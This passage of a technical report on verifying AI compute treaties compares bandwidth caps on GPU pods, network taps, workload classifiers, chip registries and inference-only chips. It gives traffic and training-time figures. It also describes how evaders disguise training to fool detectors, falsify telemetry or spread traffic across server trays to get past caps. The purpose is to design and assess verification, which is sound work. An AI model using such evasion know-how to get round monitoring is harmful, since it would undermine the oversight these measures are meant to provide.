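Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to fool the detector, using 20 types of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari tested each type on a detector that had never encountered it. Average accuracy was 92.2%, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs together. It did much worse, at 43% to 87%, when the evader had studied its inner workings. The lowest figure was for LoRA, the kind of training that a bandwidth cap also restricts least.

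Unlike a cap, a detector can reveal training that stays within a pod, such as ordinary fine-tuning. But it cannot show what inference is used for. In a run like INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, it should flag the 16 servers that computed updates but not the 44 that generated attempts. It would also not flag a pod that wrote synthetic training data, because that pod is doing inference.

The operator controls the software that reports the built-in readings, and could use it to falsify them. A cloud company can already use the readings to monitor its tenants, but a foreign verifier would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them and prove that the monitoring program is genuine. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) therefore rates workload classification as ready for use with cooperative operators but in need of more engineering for hostile ones.

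A verifier could avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the power supply directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU and took ten million measurements per second. From five-second recordings, their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. After they hardened the detector, it caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. For disguised LoRA the rate was 48% to 88%, but an extra rule targeting the weight update raised it to at least 98%.

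These results are good, but they come from a single GPU running models of 4 to 21 billion weights. A data centre has thousands of GPUs, each running part of a much larger model. The verifier would also have to install probes inside the servers and guard them, which probably means keeping staff on site.

### Chip registries and the treaty definition of a cluster

Taps, detectors and caps work only on chips that the verifier knows about, so capping every declared pod proves little if a second data centre is undeclared. A registry helps the verifier find undeclared chips. Owners report every AI chip they hold, sell or scrap, and inspectors compare the reports with sales records and the contents of data centres.

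The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal, would put nearly all AI chips under this kind of control. Its central term is the "covered chip cluster", originally any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they meet any one of three conditions:

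- they are in the same place;
- the links between their host machines carry more than 25 Gb/s in total;
- they work together over a network.

Parties would have to declare these clusters and keep them in monitored facilities.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed a 16-chip threshold by accident. The notes to *Article V*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower chip threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

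The 25 Gb/s in this definition is a legal test for whether separate machines count as one cluster, and it doesn't physically restrict how fast they exchange data. It is also 25,000 times the 1 Mb/s limit. A pod of 128 H100s with a 1 Mb/s link to the outside would still count as a covered cluster, because its chips are in one place and exceed the size threshold eightfold. The owner would have to declare it, and a physical cap could then help inspectors check its use. The notes to *Article VII* on the same website suggest low-bandwidth cables for this purpose.

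MIRI chose 25 Gb/s because links between AI servers are faster than that and almost all home connections are slower. Low-communication training has made this threshold less useful, since Google's training run across four regions needed only 2 to 5 Gb/s. The draft forbids unregistered sites from training together at any link speed. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

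In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second threshold. A cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Memory matters because a model too large to fit in one site's memory has to be split across several sites, which must then exchange activations at every pass instead of occasional updates. Under the old definition, 50 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips fell just below the computing limit but had 4,000 GB of memory, enough for a far larger model than 16 H100s can hold.

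According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the memory threshold reduces the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader would need roughly five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. According to MIRI's April announcement, this would nearly double the evader's costs, while the paper, published a month later, estimates an increase of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of sites probably matters more than the money, since each one requires purchases, premises and technicians, and anyone involved might report it.

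The 1,280 GB threshold will need regular revision. Five of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, with up to 288 GB each, already exceed it. As memory per chip grows, the rule will cover smaller groups of chips, and inspectors will have more owners to deal with.

Chips could eventually help maintain the registry. In one proposal, a server at a known location sends a chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Most chips already in use lack the protected firmware for either method, so a registry that covered them would depend on documents, inspections and informants.

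*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups and moderately effective against states. It rates bandwidth caps as weak against states and extremely burdensome. But those caps limit internet connections, and they would have to cover ordinary households because an evader could hide small sites among them. The rating does not apply to a bandwidth cap on pods inside a declared data centre.

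### Chips that cannot train

A chip that could run models but not train them would make much of this monitoring unnecessary. Such a chip is hard to design because the backward pass, which only training needs, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, as does the forward pass. A programmable chip that can do one can generally do the other.

A designer would have to take away something else that training needs. The most drastic choice is to build a model's weights permanently into the circuits so that nobody can update them, but the owner would then need new chips for every new model. A more flexible chip could load only weights and adapters that carry a regulator's digital signature. It would need tamperproof circuitry like that of a fixed set, and the regulator would have to approve every new version of every model.

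Limiting the chip to coarse number formats would be less effective. Training needs more precise numbers to accumulate small changes to the weights, but an owner can keep the precise copy on ordinary processors. Chips could also limit the performance of targeted applications, as in a 2026 proposal that Rahman and Tajdari mention. They suggest that a workload detector could trigger such a limit automatically.

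Chips sold for inference can still be used for training. Google's serving chip and NVIDIA's H20 are better suited to inference, but neither blocks the backward pass that training requires, so a buyer with enough of either could train models less efficiently.

A chip that could not compute gradients would still generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts for other chips to train on. Some training methods also avoid gradients by trying changes to the weights and keeping those that help. The MIRI draft already counts these methods as training.

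### The five approaches compared

| Approach | What it can establish | Access the verifier needs | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps with reruns | Whether the declared workloads account for the recorded traffic | Taps on the links, control over other ways out of the building, and a verification cluster both sides trust | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for outside links; 0.2–1.5% for links between computing units; the verification cluster is extra | Similar taps are in commercial use; the full system is a design |
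| Workload classification | Whether a chip is training, even inside one pod | Tamperproof readings from the chip, or probes inside the server | Almost nothing to read built-in counters; more for probes and guards | Tested on nine GPU models; protected readings still need development |
| Chip registry and cluster threshold | Where the chips are and who owns them, but not what they do | Sales records, inspections and informants | Mainly administration, inspections and moving small clusters | Possible now for large sites; difficult below about 100 chips |
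| Inference-only chips | That the chips cannot update a model | Inspection of the design and manufacture | New chips, and less flexibility for their owners | No suitable product |
| Bandwidth cap | That a pod exchanges too little data for ordinary training with other pods | Inspection of the pod's links and switching equipment | Cheap equipment, plus inspectors | Under two years by Scher and Thiergart's estimate; a small prototype exists |

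### The reply from supporters of a cap

Supporters of a cap rarely present it as a complete system. Scher and Thiergart list it among several ways to classify workloads but call it especially promising. With a cap, the verifier doesn't have to rerun any computation, so the parties don't need to agree on a verification cluster, make computation exactly repeatable or archive user conversations. Two governments could probably install a cap years before they trusted each other enough to exchange weights and data through a shared facility.

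A cap protects privacy better than taps do because it needs no record of the content. Its privacy advantage over workload classification is smaller, since classification uses readings such as power and temperature. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report treats the two methods as complementary. If verifiers could briefly run sample workloads in a data centre, they would learn what patterns of power and network activity to expect from permitted work, and could then monitor from outside.

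A cap would also make taps much more practical. A link limited to 1 Mb/s carries at most 10.8 GB a day in each direction, or about 4 TB a year, which fits on a single hard drive. Even at 1 MB/s, the total is about 32 TB a year. The taps could fingerprint everything that crossed the pod's boundary instead of taking random samples, and the prover could store all of it. Loading a new model would add hundreds of gigabytes, but the verifier could check those weights against the hash of an approved version.

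The hardest case for this combination is LoRA training inside a single pod, which needs no traffic between pods. Rahman and Tajdari's detector also did worst on disguised LoRA. But the adapter is of little use to other pods until it leaves the pod that trained it, and a tap on the capped link would record it leaving.

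## How many chips must share fast links

A bandwidth cap doesn't limit training that stays inside one pod, so the size of the pod matters as much as the cap. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart chose 128 H100s, enough to serve Llama 3.1 405B efficiently but far too few to train it in a reasonable time. Since then, operators have begun to serve models on larger groups of chips, which is a reason to allow larger pods. But chips have also become much faster. Training that would take those 128 H100s more than seven months would take one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs about three weeks, using lower-precision arithmetic.

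### Why operators spread one model over many chips

A model no longer needs a large pod just to fit in memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits each (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The whole model takes up a little over 0.8 TB, so it would just fit on three Rubin GPUs. Operators use many more chips because each chip then does more useful work.

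In a mixture-of-experts model, a chip spends much of its time reading the experts' weights from memory. Reading an expert's weights takes the same time whether one token needs that expert or a hundred do. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a typical layer, and its router sends each token to eight of them. Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. In a group of 8 chips, each chip holds 32 experts, and each expert receives 8 tokens per pass on average. In a group of 128 chips, each chip holds 2 experts, and each expert receives 128 tokens on average. Each chip in the larger group therefore reads a sixteenth as many expert weights to process the same number of tokens, and it has more memory left for users' KV caches.

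The drawback is heavy traffic between chips. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculate how much this traffic limits speed. Each token goes to nine experts, including one that all tokens use. For each expert, a chip sends about 7,000 numbers at one byte each and gets 7,000 back at two bytes each. With 32 tokens per chip, this adds up to 6 MB per layer, which takes 121 microseconds over the 400 Gb/s network cards in DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, computing on one while the other is in transit, so each layer takes twice as long, or 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, a token needs at least 14.8 milliseconds, so a conversation cannot run faster than about 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links inside a GB200 rack, the previous generation of NVIDIA's racks, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200 tokens per second.

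A cap makes it impractical to split the experts between pods. If even one of a token's experts in each layer were in another pod, the results sent back would total 14 KB for each of the 61 layers, or about 850 KB per token. A link capped at 1 MB/s could carry the results for roughly one token per second.

Even ordinary data-centre networks are slow for this purpose. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each GB/s of bandwidth can support 6.1 trillion operations per second before V4-Pro's expert traffic delays the computation. A Rubin GPU's 8-bit peak is 17,500 trillion operations per second, according to Wccftech. At DeepSeek's ratio, the GPU's 200 GB/s network connection would support only 7% of that peak, while its NVLink connection inside the rack would support 63%.

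DeepSeek's published setup uses groups of 4 servers (32 GPUs) for prefill and 18 servers (144 GPUs) for decoding. A pod with one group of each kind would need 176 GPUs, more than the 128 in the original proposal. Hardware makers are also building larger groups. Google increased its inference pod from 256 to 1,152 chips, and XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* predicts that this will speed up large models because Google can dedicate a chip to a specific part of the network. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes a rack that, like NVIDIA's, joins 72 GPUs into one fast group.

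### Moving the KV cache from prefill to decoding

Zhao and colleagues report how much cache has to move when prefill and decoding run on separate machines. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 70 KB in DeepSeek-V3, 328 KB in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB in Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the token itself needs only about two bytes. For DeepSeek-V3,

10,000 tokens per second × 70.272 KB ≈ 0.7 GB/s.

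This rate, 700 MB/s, is 700 times a cap of 1 MB/s and 5,600 times a cap of 1 Mb/s. Transferring Llama's cache would require 5.2 GB/s. The fastest installations process 10,000 tokens per second on a single GPU, so a whole pod would produce far more.

Newer models have smaller caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how quickly eight H200 GPUs produce cache from 32,000-token prompts. MiniMax-M2.5, which has a conventional design, produced about 60 Gb/s. Four hybrid models, in which most layers keep a small state of fixed size, produced between 2.6 and 8.3 Gb/s. The researchers propose running prefill for such models in a different data centre from decoding. In their example, a prefill cluster of 32 GPUs sends an average of 13 Gb/s. That fits easily on a 100 Gb/s line but is 1,600 times what a 1 MB/s cap allows.

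DeepSeek has reduced the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token, not counting a small cache for the most recent text. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 8.9 MB/s. A verifier could not simply raise the cap to allow this, because low-communication training of Llama needs only 13.1 MB/s. Compressing the cache helps, but not enough. *SmartGen* (2026) sends only the entries that a model is about to use, and describes another scheme that stores each entry in two bits. Reducing DeepSeek-V3's cache from 16 bits to two would still leave 88 MB/s.

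Both stages therefore have to stay in one pod, though the drawbacks seem tolerable. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that moving long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips would raise throughput by about 15% for the same money, a gain that a capped operator would forgo. The operator would also lose some flexibility. In an ordinary data centre, machines can switch between prefill and decoding as demand changes, and any prefill machine can help any decoding machine. With capped pods, idle machines in one pod can't relieve a shortage of prefill capacity in another.

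### Long sessions and shared caches

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make caches more important. An agent may call the model hundreds of times, each time with the history so far and a little new text. Operators therefore save the cache between calls. DeepSeek keeps the main caches of V4.1-Flash on solid-state drives or in host memory for at least 72 hours.

In an uncapped data centre, any machine can run the next step of a session. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot choose a decoding machine for each turn by its current load and send it the full cache. Keeping each session on one machine avoids most of these transfers, but in the paper's simulation the cache was still missing from the decoding machine's memory on 7.6% of turns.

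If a session has to move to another pod, the operator can send the text and recompute the cache there. In Moonshot's measurements of a model with a trillion weights, a 128,000-token prompt took 7.4 seconds of prefill on eight H200s and produced 2.4 GB of cache. Sending that cache at 1 megabyte per second would take 40 minutes. Sending the text at the same speed, at two bytes per token, would take a quarter of a second, or about two seconds at 1 megabit per second.

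Recomputing a session's history is fast, but doing it often adds a lot of computation. Suppose a session has a history of 100,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. If 7.6% of turns required recomputing the whole history, the average prefill work per turn would rise from 2,000 tokens to 9,600. Operators can avoid most of this recomputation by keeping each session in one pod and giving the pod its own storage. At 890 bytes per token, one terabyte holds the cache for more than a billion tokens. A cap therefore means operators must distribute sessions differently, but it does not make long sessions impractical.

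### Images and video

Images are a more serious problem because the files users need are themselves large. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's peak of 700 KB/s for image generation came from only four GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, 72 GPUs would produce 12.6 MB/s, almost exactly what low-communication training needs. A full pod could not send images at that rate under either proposed cap. Stronger compression would reduce the rate, perhaps several-fold, but newer GPUs also generate images faster.

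Video needs less bandwidth per unit of computation, since a short clip takes a long time to generate and compresses well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found less traffic for video than for images, with longer gaps between bursts. But if a live high-definition stream takes 5 Mb/s, a pod with a 1 MB/s cap can send out only one.

Models that read images have large inputs and small outputs. An agent that operates a computer may send a screenshot at every step. At 200 KB per screenshot, a cap of 1 MB/s lets in five per second for the entire pod, which may be serving thousands of agents.

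DeepSeek runs the vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use, on separate machines from prefill and decoding. An operator with capped links would have to move the encoder into the pod. If an image became 1,000 tokens of 7,000 numbers each, the encoder's output would be 14 MB, many times the size of the compressed picture.

Separate caps on incoming and outgoing traffic would solve much of this and would also help with loading models. The verifier could loosen only the outgoing cap for pods that generate images and only the incoming cap for pods that read them. Loosening one cap protects less than keeping both strict, and a service that edits users' videos would need both loosened.

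### What one pod can train by itself

The time that a pod needs for a training run is

time = C ÷ (N × F × u),

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, F the peak speed of one chip and u the share of that speed that the run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 128 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 230 days.

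The table applies the same 40% to larger and newer pods. The speeds for NVIDIA's chips come from Wccftech and agree with the totals NVIDIA publishes for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Those for Google's chips come from Google, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. An exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

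| Pod | Chips | Arithmetic | Peak speed (exaFLOP/s) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 pod in the original proposal | 128 | 16-bit | 0.13 | 230 days |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 16-bit | 0.16–0.18 | 160–180 days |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 16-bit | 0.29 | 100 days |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 8-bit | 1.26 | 23 days |
| TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 16-bit | 4.1 | 7 days |
| TPU 8i pod, built for inference | 1,152 | 8-bit | 11.6 | 2.5 days |
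| Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 8-bit | 42.5 | 16 hours |
| TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 4-bit | 121 | 6 hours |

The number format makes a large difference. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, and in tests on smaller models Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. But some steps still need higher precision, so 40% of the 8-bit peak is optimistic. At 20%, the Rubin rack would need 46 days. Training in 4-bit arithmetic is less proven, so the last row is best read as a lower bound. The TPU 8i figure is also uncertain, because heise online gives it as an 8-bit speed but its comparison of single chips implies a 4-bit speed. If so, the pod might need five days.

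Google's inference pod could still exceed MIRI's ceiling within a week, without any link outside the pod. An agreement that treated every fast-linked group as one pod, whatever its size, would restrict Google's training very little.

The next table shows how long three of these pods would need to train each of six known models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the training computation for four of the models, including outside estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The figures for the other two are rough estimates from the usual formula of six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 16 billion and trained on 45 trillion.

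| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 128 H100s, 16-bit | Vera Rubin rack, 8-bit | Ironwood pod, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years | 76 days | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years | 99 days | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 years | 7 months | 7 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 13 years | 16 months | 14 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 24 years | 2.4 years | 26 days |
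| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 41 years | 4.2 years | 45 days |

The original pod of 128 H100s was an obstacle to training because it would take more than two years to complete any run in the table. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats two years as the longest a developer would be willing to wait. A Rubin rack, however, could complete about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than GPT-4 needed.

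DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the most worrying entry for supporters of a cap. DeepSeek reports that it matches the best closed models on standard tests of agents but trails them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. One Rubin rack could repeat its pretraining in a little over three months. This estimate excludes post-training, failed runs and the experiments that produced the design, so one rack could not have developed the model from scratch in that time. But a government that already had the training recipe could follow it within one capped pod.

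A single Rubin rack would have enough memory to train V4.1-Flash. Training typically takes around 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. V4.1-Flash has 748 billion weights in total, so it would need about 12 TB, and the rack has 20.7 TB.

The owner of a large data centre has many such pods and can train a different model in each, which suits some ways of building a single model. To produce V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained one model to imitate them all. No data has to pass between the specialists while they train. But they all start from the same pretrained model, so the pretraining still has to fit in one pod or send data over the capped links.

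### What smaller pods would cost

The verifier can respond by making pods smaller. This reduces training capacity in proportion to the number of chips, but at first it affects inference much less. The table estimates both for Rubin GPUs. The inference columns assume the pod serves DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights take up 0.8 TB, and that each user receives 50 tokens per second, which allows 20 milliseconds per pass. The training columns assume 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

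| GPUs in the pod | Memory left for KV caches | Share of each pass spent reading weights | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training compute in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 45% | 413 days | 9 × 10²³ |
| 8 | 65% | 23% | 207 days | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 83% | 11% | 103 days | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 72 (one rack) | 96% | 3% | 23 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 576 (eight racks) | over 99% | under 1% | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

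Shrinking a pod from a full rack to 16 GPUs reduces the pod's training capacity by a factor of 4.5 but reduces inference capacity by only about 10% to 15%, depending on whether memory space or memory speed is the bottleneck. With 8 GPUs, the inference loss is about 20% to 30%. With 4, the smallest pod that could hold the model comfortably, each GPU serves only a third to a half as many users, so the price per token would nearly double or rise even more.

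These estimates are rough. They leave out the advantages of giving each expert more tokens and of dedicating chips to prefill. Including those would make small pods look worse. They also leave out the time that chips in large pods spend exchanging data, which would make small pods look better if it were counted.

Some evidence from practice suggests that small groups are workable. Moonshot's researchers ran their trillion-weight model on eight GPUs per copy, and their baseline divided 96 older GPUs into nine such groups for prefill and three for decoding. A capped pod of 32 GPUs could keep that three-to-one ratio. Google's chips give a rough indication of how much larger pods help. Its current inference chip delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, with pods 4.5 times as large. Google attributes the gain to several changes, including more on-chip memory and faster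 links, so pod size alone probably accounts for much less than 80%.

Small pods have a clearer disadvantage in speed. Reading the weights limits a 16-GPU pod to about 440 passes per second, compared with nearly 2,000 for a rack. Predicting several tokens per pass helps, and Zhao and colleagues report a 1.8-fold gain. The lower speed would hardly affect a chat service that delivers 50 tokens per second, but it would matter for services that sell very fast answers and for agents that have to reason at length before acting.

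To ensure that no pod can reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, the parties would have to limit each pod to four Rubin GPUs, according to the table. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that pods of four chips could prevent the use of very large models altogether, but four chips now have enough memory for a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

Any limit stated as a number of chips will go out of date as chips get faster. About 15 Rubin GPUs match the 8-bit computing power of the 128 H100s in the original proposal. NVIDIA's figures for 4-bit training rose from 10 to 35 petaFLOP/s per GPU in one generation, according to StorageReview. It would be better for an agreement to limit the total computing power of a pod, so that the number of chips allowed falls as they improve.

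### Falling compute requirements

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The base version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well as that of V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released earlier the same year, but took less than half as much computation to train, by the estimates above. If requirements fell, for illustration, threefold per year, a model like GPT-5 would need 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, and one Rubin rack could train it in less than six months instead of four years. An agreement that stopped large training runs might slow this progress, since some of it depends on large experiments and on data written by larger models.

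Even if a pod's computing power stays fixed, the protection against training weakens every year. The verifier would have to keep shrinking the pods, which is acceptable only if inference can still run on the smaller ones.

A pod of four Rubin GPUs running V4.1-Flash would lose only about 15% to 25% of its capacity compared with the same GPUs in a full rack. The model has 552 billion weights in its main network, which take up 0.28 TB at four bits each. Its other 196 billion weights are in lookup tables that can stay in ordinary server memory. The pod would have 76% of its memory left for caches, compared with 31% for V4-Pro, and would spend 16% of each pass reading weights instead of 45%. Because V4.1-Flash also has a much smaller KV cache, the remaining memory can hold caches for more users.

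Limiting pods to four to eight current GPUs could therefore enforce something close to MIRI's ceiling with a moderate burden on operators, provided that they served compact models. Companies whose best models are much larger than DeepSeek's would be the most affected. They would have to accept slow and expensive service, move to smaller models, or persuade the verifier to allow larger pods and watch for training inside them by other means.

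## Whether a limit can be enforced

An interconnect limit works only if data cannot leave the pod by another route and the owner cannot raise the limit without being noticed. Engineers can place the limit in monitoring software, in each server's network card, in a separate device on the cable or in the AI chip itself. Software is the quickest to install but the easiest to falsify. A limit in the chip is the hardest to remove, but most designs for one require new chips. For an agreement between rival states in the next few years, a separate device under guard looks like the most practical choice, although nobody has published a test of one against a skilled opponent.

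### Monitoring software and the July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the software version on two rented servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Each server represented a pod, and a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected them. A small program on each server read the network card's counts of bytes sent and received and passed them to a database every 15 seconds. Aaron Scher, co-author of the 2024 proposal, supervised the project.

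The forbidden workloads were fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps, and then fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. Both runs used fully sharded data parallelism, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients at every step. In the permitted workloads, Llama 2 70B answered questions, Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 generated five-second video clips. Another run trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, in which each server trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges.

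| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Less than for images, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s on average |

Ordinary training therefore used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. The earlier calculations also showed training using more bandwidth than inference, but the ratio depends on how busy the servers are. In the comparison of text, images and video, the servers received only one request every two seconds. The estimate for 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed was 1.4 MB/s, 140 times the traffic in that test.

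The monitoring tool had one alert for 15-second readings above 1 MB/s and another for servers that sent more than 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the hourly total more reliable, because single readings are noisy and a short burst can fall between two of them. DiLoCo cut the training run's total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still far above anything inference produced, and the tool flagged the run.

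The hourly alert is stricter than the 1 MB/s alert on sustained traffic. Its 2 GB threshold averages 0.56 MB/s, so a server could stay below 1 MB/s all hour and still exceed it. Image generation comes close to both thresholds. Its peak of 700 KB/s is 70% of the 1 MB/s threshold, and if the four GPUs sustained that rate for an hour, they would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alert. At half a request per second, 700 KB/s is about 1.4 MB per image, so the files were probably not heavily compressed. Smaller files would give the operator some room, though a busier or larger pod would soon use it up.

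Sarbakysh and Moskvin also recommend 1 MB/s as a hard limit, which would slow the traffic instead of just reporting it. They based the figure on their measurements and on "rough visual cues" in the graphs. At 1 MB/s, the 10 TB from ordinary training would take about 116 days to send, compared with an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. The 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take 28 hours, which is about 20 times as long as the original run but well short of the hundredfold slowdown they consider prohibitive.

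This attempt was also easy to catch, as they acknowledge by calling it naive. With the 73-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, the 100 GB would shrink to about 1.4 GB, which a 1 MB/s link can carry in 23 minutes. Such strong compression might spoil the model when the servers train alone for 500 steps at a time. Even so, the experiment does not show that a 1 MB/s limit stops the best low-communication methods, and repeating it with compressed updates would be an inexpensive way to find out.

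The test differed from a real AI data centre in other ways. The two GPUs in each server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of NVLink's speed on the same generation of chips. The models were small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, so the test did not include the mixture of parallel methods that large models need. It also left out stored KV caches, live customers, research experiments and non-AI work such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list repeating the test on better hardware as the first next step, ahead of serious attempts to defeat the mechanism.

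The largest gap is in security. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an average developer could easily falsify the readings. A security chip in the server could sign the readings to show that nobody had altered the program. But a signature covers only the links that the program monitors, and this program did not cover the separate networks that operators use to manage servers. The verifier would still have to inspect the building to count the links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see the software version as a way to build confidence within one country, where a regulator already has legal powers over the company.

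### Limits in the network card

Moving the cap to the network card puts it out of reach of the server's own software. Some network cards, known as data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors, memory and operating system. One example, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, handles up to 400 Gb/s and can isolate workloads from one another, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions*. A program on the card can hold back traffic whatever the server's main processor is doing. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* similarly argues that an upload limit could stop a model's weights from being stolen even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers that run it.

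Amodo Design, a hardware company that works on AI verification, built a limiter of this kind in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it uses DPUs to cap the bandwidth of each server tray, and they treat its success as further evidence that interconnect limits can work. They give no speeds or test results, so it is hard to judge how well the device would resist tampering. The work seems to be at an early stage, since *Fides*, an open-source test project, cites a status report in which Amodo graded new taps and bandwidth limits as "not started".

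Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to make a BlueField-3 card fingerprint all the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link. The card managed only about 162 Gb/s, because each piece of data had to cross its memory twice, and the engineers concluded that it was unsuitable. But a limit of 1 MB/s is about a twenty-thousandth of the speed the card reached, so one card could enforce the cap and also fingerprint all the traffic for later inspection.

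A tray usually has more than one network card. In the Blackwell racks described in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, each tray of four GPUs has one BlueField-3 for storage and management traffic and four other cards for the network that joins the GPUs of different racks. Capping only the BlueField-3 would leave those four cards, the main route for gradients, unrestricted. The operator would have to remove them or send their traffic through a limiter as well.

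According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, NVLink joins the GPUs across all 18 trays of a rack. This causes a further problem, because the GPUs can spread their external traffic across the trays. If each tray is limited to 1 MB/s, the rack can send 18 MB/s, more than the 13.4 MB/s that low-communication training of DeepSeek-R1 needs. To hold the rack to 1 MB/s, the verifier would have to limit each tray to about 56 KB/s. Making a tray a true four-GPU pod would require disconnecting it from NVLink.

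Both sides also have to trust the card's manufacturer and anyone who can change its firmware. In an agreement between the United States and China, either country's inspectors might not accept a card made by a company from the other. The verifier can check a signed firmware version remotely, but has to open the servers to rule out additional cards. An owner who no longer cares about being caught can load different firmware or replace the card.

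### A separate device on the cable

A device outside the servers is easier to inspect, because inspectors can see it without shutting anything down and a pod needs only one if all its cables meet there. Scher and Thiergart proposed this arrangement in 2024, with a physical switch whose position a camera can record.

The prover and the verifier do not need to agree on who makes the limiter. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for a limiter at the edge of each pod, suggests that each side could build its own device and install the two in series. All traffic would then pass through both, and the lower cap would apply. If the prover's device let too much through, the verifier's would still limit the traffic.

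Lucid Computing proposes a much looser cap than the others, 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 GPUs, averaged over a minute. That is 125 MB/s, more than twice what Lucid expects the heaviest mix of text and images to need. It is also about nine times what low-communication training of DeepSeek-R1 requires, so it would not slow such a run. Lucid accepts this because it aims to stop only the training of models much larger than those the pods serve.

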